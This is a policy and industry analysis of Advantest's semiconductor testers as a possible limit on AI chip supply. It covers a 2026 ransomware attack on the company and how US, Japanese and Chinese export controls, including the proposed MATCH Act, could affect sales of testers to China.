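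The dip in Teradyne's SoC tester revenue in the third quarter of 2026 also suggests that a shortage of testers wasn't limiting chip supply, since customers with chips waiting for a tester wouldn't have paused their purchases. The dip is evidence only about Teradyne's customers, because users of Advantest's V93000 can't quickly switch to Teradyne's testers.

Chip companies have a strong reason to own more testers than they need rather than let finished accelerators wait for one, because a tester costs far less than the chips it tests in a year are worth. If Advantest built SoC testers at a rate of 5,000 a year in July to September 2026, its sales imply an average price of about ¥280 million ($1.8 million). In the 20-minute example, one tester handles about 21,000 chips a year. Even at an assumed $10,000 per chip, those are worth $210 million, more than a hundred times the tester's price.

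The evidence suggests that testers were short at times in 2025 and 2026, which may have delayed particular products, but that they weren't the main limit on AI chip supply. The main limits were probably wafers, packaging and memory. A tester shortage should normally end sooner than a memory shortage, because Advantest needed about 15 months to expand by two thirds, while a new memory factory takes years. But a new chip with an unexpectedly long test can create a tester shortage within a few months, faster than any tester factory can expand, so the ranking of these limits could change.

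### Ways round a shortage

A manufacturer that can't get enough new testers can move its old ones to new chips, upgrading them where necessary. If the 10 million chips in the example are replaced by 10 million that take twice as long to test, the manufacturer needs about 480 additional testers rather than 950, because its old ones can do half the work. Reusing testers helps less when the old chip stays in production, as often happens while demand is strong. The upgrades also come from Advantest, and they may need the same scarce parts as a new tester.

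Testing two chips at once would halve the number of testers in the formula. Manufacturers have long done this with small chips and memory. Accelerators are harder to test in pairs because each draws so much power and occupies a large share of a tester's channels. If testing two at once requires a machine with twice the power supplies and channels, the factory saves floor space but not much equipment. Yu (2026), in a conference talk for SEMICS, recommends testing AI chips in groups on compact testers and using the time and space saved for more thorough tests. Yu adds that pairing a compact tester with a bulky handler makes little sense. SEMICS sells equipment for this kind of testing, so the talk is partly a sales pitch.

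Built-in self-test puts circuits on the chip that generate test patterns and check the results, so the tester has less data to send. The chip still occupies the tester while it tests itself, unless the manufacturer moves the work to a simpler machine. Quartr's *Advantest (6857) Investor Update summary* lists built-in self-test among the kinds of testing that have grown as chips gained pins and features. Self-test seems to have been added to other tests at least as much as it has replaced them. Designers also have to include the circuits before tape-out, so self-test can't relieve a shortage that appears once the chip is in production.

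Manufacturers can also move tests to another stage. A system-level tester can hold many chips and run each for a long time, so it suits slow tests that don't need an SoC tester's precise signals. Moving tests earlier, to wafer sort, finds bad dies before manufacturers use memory and packaging on them, though it doesn't save tester time on good dies. When memory and packaging are scarcer than tester time, an extra minute at wafer sort can raise the number of good accelerators even though it takes more tester time.

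A manufacturer that is short of testers can respond most quickly by testing each chip less. If it drops the test patterns that rarely find faults, it can ship more chips the same week. Some faults would then reach data centres, where Google already finds many faults that factories missed. A tester shortage could therefore lower the quality of AI chips before it lowered their number, and the drop in quality wouldn't show up in shipment figures.

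### The February 2026 cyberattack

A ransomware attack on Advantest in February 2026 gave a small indication of what could happen if its deliveries stopped. Ransomware locks a victim's files or computers until the victim pays. *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October Advantest was informing people that the hackers had stolen personal information from its servers. The disruption is less well established than the theft, and it remains unclear which systems stopped working and for how long.

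If the attack delayed deliveries, the delay was too short to noticeably hurt the quarter's results. Advantest reported that sales and profit for January to March 2026 set records and exceeded the projections it had made in January, before the attack. But quarterly sales can hide a short delay. A factory that lost a week in February could have caught up by the end of March and still delivered some machines late. The published summaries of analysts' questions in April and July don't mention the attack, so investors were apparently more concerned about other things.

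A longer stoppage would reduce chip supply gradually. Customers own their testers and could keep using them if Advantest's factories closed, so at first the industry would lose only new machines. At 5,000 systems a year, a month without production means about 400 fewer new SoC testers. In the 20-minute example, those machines could test about 700,000 chips a month, so the loss would matter to a company counting on them to start volume production of a new accelerator. Over several months, production of existing chips would also suffer as the testers' electronic cards failed and customers ran out of spare parts that only Advantest supplies.

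## How do export controls affect Advantest?

China accounted for about 19% of Advantest's sales in April to June 2026, or roughly ¥70 billion ($440 million). Advantest told analysts in July that SoC testers made up 80–85% of that business and memory testers about 15%. Those proportions match its tester sales worldwide. The company expects China to stay at about 20% of sales, or lower, until chip factories now under construction there open around 2028–2029.

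In January, chief executive Douglas Lefever put China's share of sales at 20% to 25%, according to RCR Wireless' *Advantest rises on the AI tide*. The share has slipped because sales elsewhere grew faster. Even at 25%, sales to China in October to December 2025 would have been only ¥68 billion, slightly less than in April to June.

Export controls have so far had no visible effect on Advantest's results. In October, the company raised its forecast for FY2026 operating income from ¥846 billion to ¥967 billion, according to 日本時事新聞. Teradyne, by contrast, moved much of its China manufacturing out of the country after US rules disrupted it in October 2022.

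Governments can restrict Advantest's business in China by controlling testers, by claiming authority over Japanese machines that contain American technology, or by controlling the chips they test.

### Are testers on the control lists?

US export rules sort goods into numbered entries, which help determine which destinations need a licence. Entry 3B002 covers only three kinds of test equipment: machines that measure how certain high-frequency components pass and reflect signals, machines that test certain microwave chips, and inspection equipment for the masks used in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns. Testers for processors or ordinary memory fall under entry 3B992, which covers other equipment for testing electronic components. That entry is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which don't require a licence for an ordinary sale to China.

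The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, left this unchanged in its last big tightening of equipment controls, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). The law firm Blank Rome (2024) lists the foreign-made equipment that the rule covers: parts of entry 3B001, for machines that make chips, and the mask-inspection part of 3B002. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article about a pending US bill, counts "advanced testers" among the tools already under control, but the wording of 3B002 doesn't support that for the machines that test AI chips.

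The 23 types of chip equipment that Japan added to its export control list in July 2023 also include no electrical testers. They cover cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and EUV mask inspection. Advantest warned in its June 2026 annual filing that its products "may also become subject to regulations". Such warnings are routine, but the wording is consistent with its main products not being on the lists yet.

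A tester that isn't on an export control list can still need a licence because of where it is going. The US requires one for goods under its jurisdiction if the seller knows they will help make advanced chips at a plant in China, or if the buyer is a company on the Entity List, a register of restricted foreign buyers. Japan's catch-all rules can also apply to unlisted goods that might be put to military use.

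These destination rules restrict Teradyne more than Advantest, because everything Teradyne ships from the United States is under American jurisdiction. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers also can't service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while Japan still lets its companies do so. ChinaTalk's examples are lithography, deposition and etching tools, not testers, but the same difference should help Advantest compete with Teradyne at those factories.

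### American technology in a Japanese tester

The United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods under two main tests. The de minimis test depends on how much controlled American content a product contains. The foreign direct product rules depend on whether the product was made with specified American technology or software, or in a factory built on it. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese vendor whose blog covers export rules, counts 11 types of these rules and explains that Japan is exempt from those written for chip equipment but not from those for companies marked with Footnote 1 or Footnote 4 on the Entity List.

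That matters because Footnote 1 marks Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, and its affiliates. Footnote 4 marks companies that Washington links to supercomputers and advanced AI chips. If Advantest ships a tester from Japan to one of these companies, or to a contractor that will use it to test their chips, it may need an American licence. Whether it does depends on which American software and technology went into the tester, which outsiders can't determine from Advantest's published documents.

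Advantest also has a substantial American business. Its annual filing lists a California subsidiary that develops test systems, another that designs system-level testers, and Essai, an Arizona company that makes test sockets. US rules apply directly to whatever these companies export from the United States. A separate rule limits the help that American citizens and residents can give advanced Chinese chip plants, but since 2023 it has exempted people who work for companies based in closely allied countries, including Japan.

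### What the MATCH Act would change

American lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to make Japanese and Dutch controls as strict as American ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up on April 22. It was still a bill in October (TIMEWELL, 2026), and according to ChinaTalk, Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill.

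*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), the revised text the committee worked from, would restrict "chokepoint" equipment across all of China, except at existing plants owned by foreign companies. It lists 3B001, 3B002 and some lithography machines from another entry, but not 3B992, so ordinary testers wouldn't be covered automatically. Officials could add them after a yearly review if they found that no country of concern made comparable equipment in high volume. Officials would judge this against the world market leader's product, which for SoC testers would be the V93000.

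Even without that finding, Advantest could lose its most advanced Chinese customers. The bill would bar a much wider range of goods from Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, from the plants of Chinese toolmakers, and from the plants of companies that ChinaTalk identifies as the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The barred goods include anything containing a chip made using American technology, and every modern tester contains many such chips. Servicing at these facilities would also need a licence, and the bill defines servicing to include calibration, training and remote software updates.

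The bill is less clear about Chinese packaging and test contractors. It refers to plants "engaged in the production" of advanced chips but doesn't define production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* count assembly and testing as production. If officials read the bill the same way, a contractor that only tests advanced processors could also lose access to Advantest's machines.

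Baumgartner's text would give allied governments 240 days, extendable once by 60 days, to adopt equivalent controls before the United States imposed its own on their companies. The version introduced in early April allowed only 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Under either version, Advantest would have less than a year to adjust, and customers who expected the ban could use that time to stock up on testers and spare parts.

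### How controls on AI chips and HBM affect testing

When governments restrict AI chips rather than testers, they can change both where companies test chips and how many they make.

Export controls most directly affect where chips are tested. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and OSATs procedures for checking who is behind an order. They have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance through packaging by an approved contractor. In November 2026 the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers based in restricted countries with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Chinese designer that can't use a Taiwanese foundry has to have its chips made in China, so they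 are tested there too.

The November rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-owned company that meets reporting requirements. Malaysia and Singapore have many packaging and test plants, so some chip companies may prefer to test elsewhere. Advantest can sell a tester to a plant in Taiwan as easily as to one in Malaysia, so the change would cost it little.

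The rule is also meant to stop overseas data centres from supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This restriction shouldn't reduce testing much while AI chips are scarce. If a data centre in Malaysia can't get a licence for 10,000 accelerators, another buyer will probably take them, and the chips need the same tests whoever buys them. If supply caught up with demand, the lost orders would start to reduce testing.

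Chip controls probably increase demand for testers inside China. The 2024 rule restricted sales of HBM, which gives Chinese memory makers a reason to develop their own stacks and buy the machines to test them. New production also tends to have low yields. To find 100 good dies, a factory has to probe 125 if 80% are good and 250 if only 40% are. Bad dies often fail early in the test, so tester time rises, but by less than the number of dies.

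Testers can also affect whether US export controls apply to a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's product rules treat testing equipment as a possible "major component" of a foreign plant. If that equipment is the product of specified American technology, it can help bring the plant's chips under US jurisdiction. A factory that replaced its American production tools but kept its American testers might therefore still fall under US rules.

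### Chinese measures against Japan

China has also imposed trade measures, which could in principle affect Advantest's supplies. In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese entities on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026). Chinese exporters can't sell dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses) to entities on the control list, and they face closer checks when selling to those on the watch list. *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (闫, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that China's commerce ministry said it wanted to curb Japan's "re-militarization and nuclear ambitions".

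When Advantest answered analysts' questions a month later, it mentioned no loss of Chinese supplies. The measures could still affect the company through a Japanese supplier that buys Chinese materials. Its long-term purchase contracts and "die banks" (stocks of partly processed wafers that suppliers can finish when Advantest needs the chips) give it some protection.

ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that Japan objected in September to Chinese controls that would limit Japanese exports of a chipmaking chemical. The controls could hurt Japanese chemical companies, but they don't restrict anything Advantest buys.

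### Would tester controls slow Chinese AI chips?

A ban would cut Chinese companies off from their best-established source of high-end testers. They would also lose replacement cards, software updates and the engineers who help adapt a tester to a new processor. The effect would grow over time, as it would in a long stoppage at Advantest's factories, and new chips would come to need more power and higher signal speeds than the old testers could provide.

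FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, similarly argues that ending service could make Huawei's existing lithography machines obsolete within a few years. But lithography machines need constant maintenance and use up parts such as lasers, while testers have fewer parts that wear out. Many of those parts, such as sockets and probe cards, come from several suppliers. ChinaTalk points out that the engineers who service foreign tools in China are mostly Chinese and would stay if their employers left. They could keep many testers running, though a broken card with Advantest's own electronics would be harder to replace.

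A bigger obstacle to such a ban is that China needs few testers for AI chips. At the average price of about ¥280 million estimated earlier, China's spending on Advantest's SoC testers in April to June 2026 would buy about 200 machines. If Chinese companies made 2 million accelerators a year and each needed 20 minutes of final test, they would need about 95 testers, or six weeks' worth of purchases. If each chip took an hour, they would need about 285, or less than five months' worth. Wafer sort would add to these numbers, but China already owns many testers that it could move from phone chips to AI chips if it had suitable cards for them.

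How much a ban would hurt also depends on Chinese tester makers. Advantest's annual filing names Hangzhou Changchuan and Beijing Huafeng (known as Accotest) among its main competitors. Accotest built its business on testers for analogue and power chips, which need far fewer fast digital channels than an accelerator. Both companies have since developed SoC testers, but there is little public evidence of how these perform on large AI processors.

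Chinese customers still spend well over ¥50 billion a quarter on Advantest's SoC testers, even though a domestic machine would free them from the risk of a foreign ban. This suggests that Chinese testers can't yet replace Advantest's V93000 for at least some chips. The spending doesn't show how large the gap is, because some customers may be buying only to avoid rewriting their test programs. Advantest told analysts in April that it leads in the technical capabilities China needs, but it has a commercial interest in saying so.

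A ban would weaken one of the main reasons to stay with Advantest and give Chinese tester makers the customers and production experience they need to improve. The MATCH Act might slow them down, because it would also restrict sales of foreign parts to Chinese toolmakers. If testers count as chipmaking equipment under the bill, Changchuan and Accotest could lose access to the specialised chips that Advantest itself struggles to buy.

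The cost to Advantest would depend on how broad the ban is. If China accounts for 19% of forecast FY2026 sales, Advantest's business there would bring in about ¥354 billion in revenue and, at the company's average margin, about ¥184 billion in operating income. A ban limited to advanced plants would cost less. While testers are scarce, Advantest could also sell many of the machines to customers elsewhere. The loss would be larger in a downturn, when there would be no other buyers for them. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) describes Japanese equipment suppliers as already reassessing their exposure to China.

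A narrower control could cover only the cards, software and support needed to test the most powerful processors. It would cost Advantest less and would not affect most testing of phone and car chips. But officials would have to find a limit on power or signal speed that separates AI chips from other large processors, which would be difficult because the V93000 uses very similar configurations for GPUs and CPUs. The United States and Japan could enforce such a limit on SoC testers without other countries because Teradyne and Advantest dominate that market. Memory testers would be harder to control without South Korea's cooperation, because its tester makers could take over Advantest's sales to CXMT.
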